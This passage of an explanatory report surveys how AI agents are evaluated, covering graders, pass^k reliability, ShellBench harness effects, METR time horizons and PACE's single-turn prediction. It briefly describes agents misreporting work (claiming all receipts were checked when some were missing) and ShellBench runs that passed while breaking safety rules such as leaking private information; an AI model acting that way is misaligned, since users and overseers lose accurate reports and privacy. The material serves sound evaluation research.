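The version with one error identifies agents that have only learned to do nothing. To make the closed folder a fair test of restraint, the developer should also run a version in which the agent is allowed to open it, and confirm that the agent can find and read the receipts there.

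If the receipts for 20 of the 98 lines are missing or blocked, an agent should get full marks for comparing the other 78 correctly and naming the 20 it could not check. It should fail if it reports that it checked all 98, even if the 78 comparisons are correct.

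## How agent performance is tested

A model's scores on the five versions of the expense task depend partly on how the developer runs and grades the tests.

### The parts of a test

An agent test has six parts:

- Tasks: the requests, each with a definition of success.
- Environment: the files, websites and services the agent acts on. Every run should start from the same state, because an agent that finds a list left over from the previous run has an easier job.
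- Harness: the software around the model.
- Limits: the maximum number of steps, tokens, minutes or dollars.
- Grader: the person, program or model that decides whether a run succeeded.
- Repeated runs: several attempts at each task, which show how much the result varies.

Each part of a test can change the score even when the model stays the same. For example, *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats any run interrupted by a timeout or crash until one finishes, so its scores measure the quality of an agent's finished work but not how often the agent fails to finish. Counting timeouts as failures could lower the same agent's score.

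### Four ways to grade a run

| Method | How it could grade the expense task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | Confirm that the ledger is unchanged and the list contains the right lines | Misses actions that leave no trace, such as reading a forbidden file |
| Program | Recalculate each difference and test whether the accounting software can import the list | Can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form |
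| Rubric | Score the list, the explanations and the report of missing receipts separately | Covers only the criteria its writers thought of |
| Model judge | Have a language model decide whether each explanation is clear and fits the receipt | Makes mistakes and can vary between readings |

The methods overlap, since a program usually checks the final state and a model judge often applies a rubric. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, OSWorld, a set of 361 computer tasks, gives the agent a virtual machine and grades the result with an evaluation function. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of personal errands on a simulated desktop, uses a model judge instead. The judge receives one rubric item at a time, with instructions to ignore all other requirements.

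*MyPCBench* reports both a partial-credit score, which adds up the weights of the items the agent satisfied, and a perfect score, which counts only runs that satisfied all of them. Partial credit makes sense for a draft that someone will finish, but not for a payment, which fails if the account number is wrong even when every other detail is correct.

### Grading open-ended work with EverydayBench

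Many requests have no single right answer. EverydayBench consists of 77 such tasks on the live web, including shopping, travel planning and research. In one, the agent searches public listings for a studio to rent and recommends one to three properties. Several recommendations can be correct, and a correct one can become wrong if the rent changes.

Huang and colleagues deal with this by fixing the criteria in advance and leaving the answer open. Each task has 7.6 criteria on average, and at least three people agree on them. They send each criterion down one of three routes:

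1. A program checks whatever the submission alone can settle. For the studio, it recalculates the monthly cost and confirms that it is under the limit.
2. A model compares factual claims with the web pages the agent cited, as they stand at the time of grading. A page that won't load makes a claim unverified, not false.
3. A model judge, GPT-5.4, scores each component of the work from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of what deserves a 1, a 3 and a 5. It also sees the findings from the first two routes.

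The overall score is a weighted average of the component scores. A task passes if the overall score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3. The findings from the first two routes inform the judge but can't fail a task by themselves, so an agent can pass despite an unsupported claim if the judge considers it minor.

The researchers compared the judge model with two human reviewers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The model's agreement with the reviewers on whether a page supported a claim averaged 0.71, compared with 0.81 between the reviewers. For component scores, the figures were 0.63 and 0.64, respectively. The graders also caught 90.7% of the errors that the researchers planted in agents' work, such as a changed price.

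Splitting up the grading made it more consistent. When the researchers graded the same 50 runs five times each, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for a judge that used one general prompt for every task.

When agents' work is graded against live web pages, the score depends on the grading date. The average score for one fixed set of outputs fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30, because the web had changed. Comparing one model's June score with another's August score is therefore fair only if the same grader checked both sets of work soon after the agents finished. When three agents repeated the tasks a month later and the researchers graded the new work promptly, the agents' ranking stayed the same.

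Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, each passing 42 tasks (54.5%), followed by GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with 38 each (49.4%). With one run per task, a four-task difference could easily be due to chance. Across all 23 combinations of model, harness and effort, agents passed 32.3% of tasks.

The component scores also show where agents lose points. Among four of the strongest combinations, the most common research fault was claiming more than the source supported. For example, when a bookshop asked for ways to expand its newsletter, Opus 5.5 proposed rewarding referrals with anything from a public mention to store credit, but the cited page supported only the public mention. Cheaper models more often failed to deliver a valid output file, with 7.1% of runs affected, compared with 0.3% for the stronger group.

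### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most benchmarks report pass@1, the probability that a single run succeeds. An agent that handles the same kind of request every day also needs to succeed repeatedly. Pass^k measures this as the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, so it rises with k while pass^k falls.

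τ-bench, the test of simulated customer service, made pass^k well known in 2024. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. People often cite this drop as evidence of erratic behaviour, although 25% is much higher than one might expect. If every task had the same 61% chance of success and the runs were independent, pass^8 would be 0.61^8, or about 2%.

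Tasks that differ in difficulty can explain the gap. Each row in this table describes an imaginary agent with the same pass@1:

| Chance of success on each task | pass@1 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% on every task | 61% | 2% |
| 92% on half the tasks, 30% on the other half | 61% | 26% |
| 100% on a quarter, 48% on the rest | 61% | 25% |

For a task with success probability p, pass^8 is p^8, and the benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. Nearly all of that average comes from the easy tasks. In the second row, pass^8 is about 0.51 for the easy tasks (0.92^8) and less than 0.0001 for the hard ones (0.30^8), so the average is about 0.26.

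The agents in the last two rows score almost the same on both measures but need different supervision. The agent in the third row can do a quarter of the tasks unsupervised, while the agent in the second needs supervision on every task because it fails about one run in twelve even on the easy half. A developer should therefore check the success rate for each task as well as the averages.

To estimate pass^k, a tester can run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate the chance that k runs drawn from those n are all successes:

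pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With eight successes in ten runs, pass^3 for that task is 56/120, or 47%. Simply cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, which is slightly too high on average.

The same pattern appears in current models. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single runs on ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks. In *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, Koc (2026) reports that it passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times. If every task had the same 62.5% chance of success, those figures would be about 95% and 24%. Instead, Astra passed about half the tasks every time, failed about a quarter every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Koc notes that some of this variation may come from the judge, which graded each run only once.

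### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) treats reliability as more than repeated success. Its evaluation, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrows four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measures them with twelve metrics:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs have similar outcomes, actions and costs.
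- Robustness: whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability: whether the agent's confidence indicates how likely it is to be right.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results.

The researchers tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of research questions, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times under normal conditions. Other runs used reworded requests, altered data formats or tools that failed at random.

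Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Over five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the metric is meant to measure predictability regardless of accuracy. A high consistency score alone is therefore not a reason to choose an agent.

The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. It leaves out safety because an average could hide rare but serious harm. Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

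Consistency improved least. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their token use varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most models handled failing tools well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request.

To test self-assessment, the researchers asked each agent after a run how confident it was that it had succeeded. They measured calibration, which is whether the stated confidence matches the success rate, and discrimination, which is whether the agent gives successful runs higher confidence than failed ones. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which runs to check.

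Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. For an unattended agent, discrimination is often more useful than calibration, because a harness could send low-confidence runs to a person.

The size of the reliability gap depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues define reliability. An agent that reaches the right answer by a different route each time loses points, which is reasonable for work that auditors will review but less so for research. The researchers acknowledge that these choices are subjective. They also used only one harness per benchmark, and the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, no longer lead. HAL's *Key Findings* warns that an agent's reliability can differ considerably between benchmarks.

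### ShellBench and everyday work

The OpenClaw Foundation, which develops an open-source harness, created ShellBench with several partners. The first version, from November 2026, covered 12 models in five harnesses, with 53,100 runs. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger version from December, with 19 models and 84,600 runs.

The 100 tasks follow patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. A typical request is 43 words long and comes with a workspace of 188 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. A model judge grades 90 of the tasks against a rubric, and code grades the other 10. Of the 721 rubric criteria, 381 concern safety, such as keeping private information out of an email. A run passes only if it meets every criterion.

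In one task, the agent picks a restaurant for a group and names the files that support its choice. Agents picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 runs, but only 220 runs passed. In 518 of the failed runs, the agent's only fault was not naming all the required files. Those runs would satisfy someone booking dinner but not an auditor, so a developer should check which criteria a model failed before ruling it out.

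*OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that 51% of failures in the November version involved missing information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already found the information but left it out.

*Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 15.7% of all runs in the same version failed at least one safety check. *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports safety failures in 2,589 of the 26,151 runs that met the correctness requirements, or about a tenth. A grader that checked only correctness would have passed these 2,589 runs.

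The December results show how much the harness affects performance. Each best or worst result in the table comes from 900 runs in one harness across three effort settings.

| Model | Average of five harnesses | Best harness | Worst harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 65.3% (Pi) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | 9.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 65.3% (Hermes) | 60.0% (OpenClaw and Codex) | 5.3 |
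| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 64.7% (Hermes) | 53.2% (Claude Code) | 11.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 63.7% (Codex) | 54.1% (Claude Code) | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 49.3% (Hermes and OpenClaw) | 45.1% (Codex) | 4.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30.0% | 35.4% (Claude Code) | 19.6% (Codex) | 15.8 |

No harness was best for every model. The 18 models that ran in all five harnesses averaged between 42.2% and 44.7%, depending on the harness, but the order of the leading models changed more noticeably. Fable 5.2 beat Astra by 7.6 percentage points in Claude Code and trailed it by 4.7 in Codex.

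Koc and colleagues compared the effects of model choice and harness choice by measuring the gap between the best and worst results. With the harness fixed, the median gap between models was 47.9 points. With the model fixed, the median gap between harnesses was 8.3 points. Among the five best models, these gaps were 7.9 and 9.6 points respectively, so someone choosing among leading models has reason to test harnesses as carefully as models.

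The leading models differed more in cost than in accuracy. Astra used an estimated $1.10 in tokens per run, and GPT-6.1 Sol used an estimated 19 cents. Dividing by the pass rates gives $1.76 per successful run for Astra and 31 cents for Sol. These figures leave out the cost of finding and fixing failed runs, which would be nearly the same for both.

GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models tested on ShellBench, also wrote the scenarios behind the tasks and judged the results. A second judge from another company would make the ranking more convincing, although GPT-6.1 Sol's role as judge doesn't show that it favoured its own work. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14 points above Claude Opus 5.5 on ShellBench but five points below it on EverydayBench. The benchmarks use different tasks, criteria, judges and effort settings, so both results could be right.

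### Comparing harnesses fairly

A comparison of harnesses is fair only if everything else stays the same. On EverydayBench, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.5% of tasks in Codex, 22.1% in Goose, 20.8% in Pi and 13.0% in Qwen Code. Huang and colleagues conclude that the harness makes a substantial difference. But the model ran at high effort in Codex and at medium effort in the other three. GPT-6 Sol, run at medium effort in both Qwen Code and Codex, passed 32.5% of tasks in Qwen Code and 28.6% in Codex. At least part of Codex's lead with GPT-5.6 Luna may therefore come from the effort setting.

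A model's score can depend even on the adapter, the software that links the harness to the test. On the coding benchmark *Claw-SWE-Bench*, GLM 5.1 solved 19.1% of tasks in OpenClaw with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. Like GPT-5.6 Sol's jump from 18% to 84% on SkillHorizon's finance tasks, this gap shows that a low score may reflect the setup more than the model.

### How METR fits a time horizon

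METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it, regardless of how long the agent runs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for successive versions of the test.

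The calculation starts with human times. Version 1.1 has 228 tasks, mostly in software. Several engineers attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it uses an expert's estimate or similar value because measured times are missing or unsuitable. Each model then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

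ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and α and β are the values that best fit the results. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Suppose a model has an α of 6 and a β of 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 2^10 minutes, or about 17 hours. For an 80% chance of success, the log-odds are ln(4), or 1.39, and the horizon falls to about 3.4 hours. The 17-hour figure would badly mislead someone who needed the agent to succeed four times in five.

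In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

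Models did worse on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on tasks with checkable answers is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do open-ended work. An agent that can compare 98 receipts with a ledger may still be poor at deciding which discrepancies to investigate.

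### What a longer horizon means

In METR's curve, each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes the task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in log₂(t), where t is the human time, with a flexible curve that has the same shape for every model.

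Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves predicted results for tasks outside the fitted data better on average than the straight line did, on all 12 measures.

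The correction mostly affects older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They warn, however, that the relationship could change for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the data.

Their analysis also supports the explanation of τ-bench's pass^8. If the time a task takes a person determined a model's chance of success, and repeated runs were independent, all runs of a task would have the same outcome for about 60% of model-task pairs, but they did for 83%. Among tasks that take a person equally long, a model thus tends to succeed at some every time and fail at others every time.

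### Contamination, faulty graders and saturation

A test can also mislead when the model has seen the answers, the grader is wrong, or the tasks have become too easy.

Contamination means that test tasks or their solutions were in a model's training data. If a model would otherwise solve 50% of a benchmark's tasks, but a fifth of them have leaked and it solves 95% of those, its score rises to 59%, and a reader can't tell why from the score alone. OSWorld is vulnerable because some of its tasks come from public forums and tutorials. Epoch AI rates its contamination risk as medium, but this rating doesn't measure how much scores are inflated. An agent with web access may also find answers during the test. ShellBench limits the exposure by designating only 20 of its 100 tasks for release, and a developer can do the same by keeping some tasks private.

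Cuadron and colleagues, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, found errors in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. If those errors made all 24 impossible to pass, a perfect agent would score 52%. In HAL's comparison of the full set with the 26 sound tasks, removing the faulty tasks significantly raised accuracy. It also improved most agents' calibration, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Evaluators can find such errors by reading failed runs, and can check whether the grader is too lenient by reading some successful ones.

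A test is saturated when models pass so many of its tasks that it can no longer separate them. By early 2026, this had happened to the test behind METR's time horizons. The original calculation relied mostly on tasks that took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A model with twice the horizon could easily have produced the same results.

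METR's November update added much longer tasks, which give the test some room again to measure stronger models. But the times humans need for long tasks are more often estimated than measured, so the scale is less certain in the range where the best models now fall.

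## Whether single-turn scores predict agent performance

These agent tests are expensive. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, costs about $1.19 per problem, or roughly $600 in total. All 541 prompts in IFEval, a single-turn test, cost about $3. If single-turn scores predicted agent performance well, developers could skip many of the agent tests.

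Researchers usually measure this with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means perfect agreement between two tests, 0 means one score gives no information about the other, and a negative value means models that score higher on one test tend to score lower on the other. An ordinary correlation uses the scores themselves, while a rank correlation uses only the order of the models.

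### General benchmarks

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared published scores for 12 models and found little connection between results on general tests and on agent benchmarks, though not every model had a score on every test. The general tests included MMLU (knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and EvalPlus (short programming problems). The agent benchmarks covered software repair, command-line work and customer service.

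Most of the correlations were weak, and most were negative. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU had SWE-bench Verified scores that spanned 30 points. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, yet it repaired software about as well as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, which scored above 92. Correlations this weak in so few models could easily be due to chance, so the negative values don't show that knowledge or mathematical ability makes a model a worse agent.

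The comparison also differs from the one a buyer would make, because the general scores came from base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions and use tools. The agent scores came from the finished versions. Qin and colleagues chose this design to help developers judge a model early in training. Scores from finished models might predict agent performance better, because two base models with equal scores can become very different agents if one receives much more agent training afterwards.

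The single-turn format itself doesn't seem to prevent scores from predicting agent performance. Qin and colleagues also wrote about 6,000 single-turn questions based on real agent and human work. A typical question presents a task and the first steps of a successful run, then asks for the best next step. Base models' scores on these questions correlated strongly with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some questions use software problems closely related to that benchmark, which probably helped, but scores on the web research questions also correlated strongly.

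*AgentVQA* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about images. Its spatial planning questions ranked 12 models in nearly the same order as the physical tasks in SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark (rank correlation 0.895). Single-turn questions can therefore be informative about agent performance if they require a decision that an agent would have to make.

### Long documents and long runs

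Because an agent's context grows long during a run, Li and colleagues checked whether tests with long documents predict agent performance. They gave the ten models from General AgentBench three such tests: LongBench v2, HELMET and MRCR. All three supply the text in advance and require no action.

The study found weak correlations between single-turn scores and agent performance overall, and almost none for coding and tool use. MRCR, which tests whether a model can keep track of repeated references across a long text, correlated moderately with the reasoning tasks. Those tasks resemble MRCR because they mostly involve extracting figures from long documents and calculating with them.

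However, Li and colleagues correlated the size of the gap between each pair of models on the two tests, ignoring which model was ahead. These correlations therefore don't directly measure whether the better model on one test is also better on the other. An ordinary correlation between the models' average scores is a moderate 0.46. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the data are consistent with both no relationship and a strong one.

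The correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best average on the long-document tests but ranked sixth on the agent tasks. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.70. The table shows average scores for six of the ten models. In one version of the agent tasks, the agent had only the tools meant for that kind of task, and in the other it had all 301 tools.

| Model | Long-document tests | Agent, relevant tools | Agent, all tools |
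|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8 | 44.4 | 32.4 |
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 60.9 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.4 | 44.3 | 30.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8 | 48.4 | 45.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 39.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.2 | 36.6 | 26.1 |

When agents have only the relevant tools, the correlation across all ten models is 0.69. The long-document tests may therefore predict agent performance reasonably well unless the agent also has to ignore hundreds of irrelevant tools, which none of these tests measures. Ten models are too few to be sure that the two correlations differ.

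### Benchmark gains and user ratings

Even a benchmark that tests agents directly may not predict how satisfied people are with them. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 36,000 sessions in which about 15,000 people used the coding agent OpenHands for their own work. Users could rate the agent from one to five stars whenever it finished a piece of work, and they rated 1,747 sessions. The researchers randomly assigned models to sessions, then compared the changes in ratings with the changes in benchmark scores for seven types of task.

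From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, task types with larger benchmark gains tended to have larger gains in ratings, with a correlation of 0.66. From Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5, the paper reports a correlation of −0.18 in its table and −0.11 in its text, but the seven pairs of changes in that table produce a correlation of about 0.3. With only seven task types, none of these correlations differs reliably from zero.

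The direction of the changes is better evidence that benchmark scores and user ratings don't match. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users rated it lower on four of the seven task types and significantly lower overall. For writing programs from scratch, its benchmark score was 19 points higher but its user rating was 17.9% lower. The benchmarks are designed for an agent that works alone on a well-specified task, whereas these users sent the agent a median of ten messages per session.

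This study provides little evidence about single-turn tests, because its benchmarks were mainly agent benchmarks. But it does show a limit of predicting benchmark scores, since even a perfect forecast of GPT-5's results would have misled someone who wanted to know which agent users would prefer.

### How PACE makes a prediction

Song and colleagues approached the problem differently. Instead of asking whether a whole single-turn benchmark predicts agent performance, they searched 19 such benchmarks for the individual questions that do. The pool had about 44,000 items, including knowledge questions, programming problems, planning puzzles, function calls from BFCL and questions about images. They chose a separate set of 100 items for each of four agent benchmarks:

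1. They collect the scores of a group of models, called calibration models, on every single-turn item and on the agent benchmark.
2. For each item, they calculate the rank correlation between the models' scores on that item and their average scores on the agent benchmark. A strong correlation in either direction makes the item relevant, because an item that better agents tend to get wrong is also informative.
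3. They use singular value decomposition, a method for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers, to measure how much each item contributes to the overall differences between models. This contribution is the item's leverage.
4. They choose some items for relevance alone and the rest for relevance multiplied by leverage, making 100 in total.
5. They fit a regression to each of the two groups and combine the two predictions in a weighted average.

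Each regression predicts the agent score as a weighted sum,

predicted score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where x₁ to xₙ are a model's scores on the items in that group. The weights w are the values that bring the predictions closest to the calibration models' actual agent scores. Because an agent benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, those actual scores are themselves uncertain. The researchers therefore redraw the agent tasks at random 300 times and fit the weights to all the resulting averages. To predict which of two models is better, they fit a separate regression to the differences between models' item scores.

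The search could easily find meaningless patterns. With only 13 calibration models, a few hundred of 44,000 irrelevant items would by chance have a correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, with the agent scores. The researchers therefore held out each of the 14 models in turn, chose the items and fitted the weights using the other 13, and predicted the held-out model's score.

Their comparison included lasso, a standard regression method that selects items and fits weights in a single step. Lasso reproduced the scores of the models used to fit it with an average error of 0.5 points and a rank correlation of 0.99, but on unseen models its error rose to 5.7 points and its rank correlation fell to 0.46.

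### What PACE found

The 14 models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified; SWE-bench Multimodal, whose software problems include images; SWT-Bench, in which agents write tests that expose a fault; and GAIA, which consists of research questions. All agents ran in OpenHands. The table gives results for models left out of the fitting.

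| Agent benchmark | Average error in points | Rank correlation | Better of two models identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 78.5% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85.4% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90.1% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84.4% |

Guessing would identify the better of two models half the time, so the selected items do contain useful information. Song and colleagues estimate that getting equally good predictions from a random sample of the agent tasks would cost about 100 times as much. The saving applies only to new models, because someone must first run a dozen or more models on both the agent benchmark and the whole pool of single-turn items.

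The number of items matters little. With 25 items, the average error was 4.0 points and the rank correlation was 0.83, slightly higher than with 100 items. With 500 items, the share of pairs in the right order rose to 89.3%.

PACE still puts about one pair of models in six in the wrong order. Some pairs are easy to order because one model is far ahead, but developers rarely need a prediction for those. PACE's average error is 3.8 points per model, so a predicted lead of two or three points is weak evidence that the leading model would be the better agent.

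### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that the average score on a saturated test hides the few questions on which models still differ. Suppose two models take a 1,000-question test and both correctly answer the same 900 easy questions. Of the remaining 100, 40 require a skill that agents need and 60 are unrelated to agent work.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions (900) | 900 | 900 |
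| Questions that require the agent skill (40) | 30 | 10 |
| Unrelated questions (60) | 20 | 38 |
| Whole test | 95.0% | 94.8% |

The averages are nearly equal, but A answers 75% of the relevant questions and B only 25%. PACE could select those 40 questions, while a comparison of whole benchmarks would miss the difference. This fits the scores that Qin and colleagues gathered, in which most models scored 80% to 90% on MMLU and GSM8K but from about 20% to over 60% on SWE-bench Verified. Small differences in accuracy can also become large ones on agent tasks because errors compound over many steps.

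The choice of models matters too. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* explains that a comparison spanning several years tends to produce high correlations, because a recent model beats a much older one at almost everything. If all the models are similar, differences in general ability shrink, while differences in training and plain measurement noise remain. Statisticians call this range restriction. If a correlation is r across a wide group of models, and a narrower group has only a fraction u of the original spread in single-turn scores, the correlation in the narrower group is

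r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

For an original correlation of 0.8 and a group of models with a third of the original spread, the formula gives a correlation of 0.41. It assumes that a one-point gain on the single-turn test still predicts the same gain on the agent benchmark and that the prediction errors are as large as before. The correlation falls because the models' true differences are now small compared with those errors. A developer choosing among leading models is in this situation, and can expect general scores to predict agent performance less well than a chart of many older and newer models would suggest.

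Weak correlations among similar models may also reflect real specialisation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one general ability accounts for much of the variation across benchmarks. A second, much smaller pattern separates models that are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. This pattern is only borderline significant, but if real, it would matter most among models of similar general ability and could even produce negative correlations like those in *APTBench*.

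Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a good prediction. *AgentVQA* reports rank correlations of 0.67, 0.59 and 0.44 with three general tests, and concludes that general visual reasoning doesn't reliably predict competence as an agent. Song and colleagues present PACE as a reliable way to estimate agent performance, though its rank correlation for SWE-bench Verified is also 0.67.

### How much 14 models can show

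The figure of 0.67 is very uncertain. To find an approximate confidence interval for a correlation r across n models, a statistician first converts it to a scale on which the uncertainty has nearly the same size everywhere:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

For a correlation of 0.67, z is 0.81. Its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.30 with 14 models, so the 95% interval for z is about 0.22 to 1.40. Converted back to correlations, that is 0.22 to 0.89, so PACE's ranking for SWE-bench Verified could be nearly useless or very good. With 100 models and the same correlation, the interval would be 0.55 to 0.77.

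This calculation treats the 14 predictions as independent, which is not quite right because any two share 12 calibration models. Song and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their main results. The correlation for SWT-Bench is 0.89, with an interval from about 0.68 to 0.96. This overlaps the interval for SWE-bench Verified, so the data don't establish that PACE works better on one than on the other. The SWE-bench Verified result also depends heavily on the fitting method. Its rank correlation falls from 0.67 to 0.39 when the fitting omits the random redrawing of agent tasks.

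The average error of 2.1 points on SWE-bench Verified is less impressive than it looks, because errors can be small when the models' scores are close together. Lasso's average error on the same benchmark was only 2.8 points, although its rank correlation was just 0.15.

All 14 models in the PACE study came out in 2025 or early 2026, so years of general progress can't explain its correlations. But these are no longer the leading models, and Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow when a new model differs substantially from the calibration models, so they recommend updating the calibration group regularly. They also warn that developers could train a model on a published set of 100 items, which would raise its predicted score without making it a better agent.

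### What the selected items reveal about capabilities

Song and colleagues label each source benchmark with the capabilities it requires and count how many of the 100 selected items involve each capability. An item can count towards more than one.

| Capability | GAIA | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multimodal | SWT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
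| Checking and testing | 51 | 24 | 35 | 56 |
| Planning | 39 | 11 | 27 | 56 |
| Understanding images | 20 | 65 | 25 | 44 |
| Finding information | 6 | 34 | 10 | 34 |
| Tool calling | 11 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Error recovery | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Every item in the pool counts as both instruction following and reasoning, so any 100 items would have scored 100 in the top two rows. Those scores therefore don't show how important either capability is for agents.

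The overlapping labels also make some of the other rows look more informative than they are. For SWT-Bench, the 56 items for planning and the 56 for checking are the same items, all from the PlanBench benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, the 34 items for finding information all come from VisualWebBench, whose questions are about images of web pages, so they also count towards understanding images.

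SWE-bench Verified does not require a model to understand images. Song and colleagues suggest that the visual questions are useful because they separate leading models sharply, whereas most of those models can already handle the direct coding questions. Scores on the visual questions may reflect general ability or some feature of the models' training. Either way, training a model to solve more visual puzzles would not necessarily make it better at repairing software.

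The same caution applies to the low numbers. If all 14 models made tool calls equally well, tool-calling items couldn't separate them and PACE would have no basis for selecting any, even though an agent that can't call tools would fail every task. The numbers also depend on the pool, in which only one of the 19 source benchmarks, BFCL, tests tool calling and only two involve error recovery. PACE therefore shows which available questions distinguish these models, but it doesn't show which capabilities cause an agent to succeed.

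*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) makes the more modest case that single-turn tests are useful because they can check the prerequisites for agent work, such as following instructions, planning and choosing the right tool. A model that can't fill in the arguments of a single tool call is a poor candidate for the expense task, but a model that passes this test may still misread receipts or stop at line 60.

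### What PACE left untested

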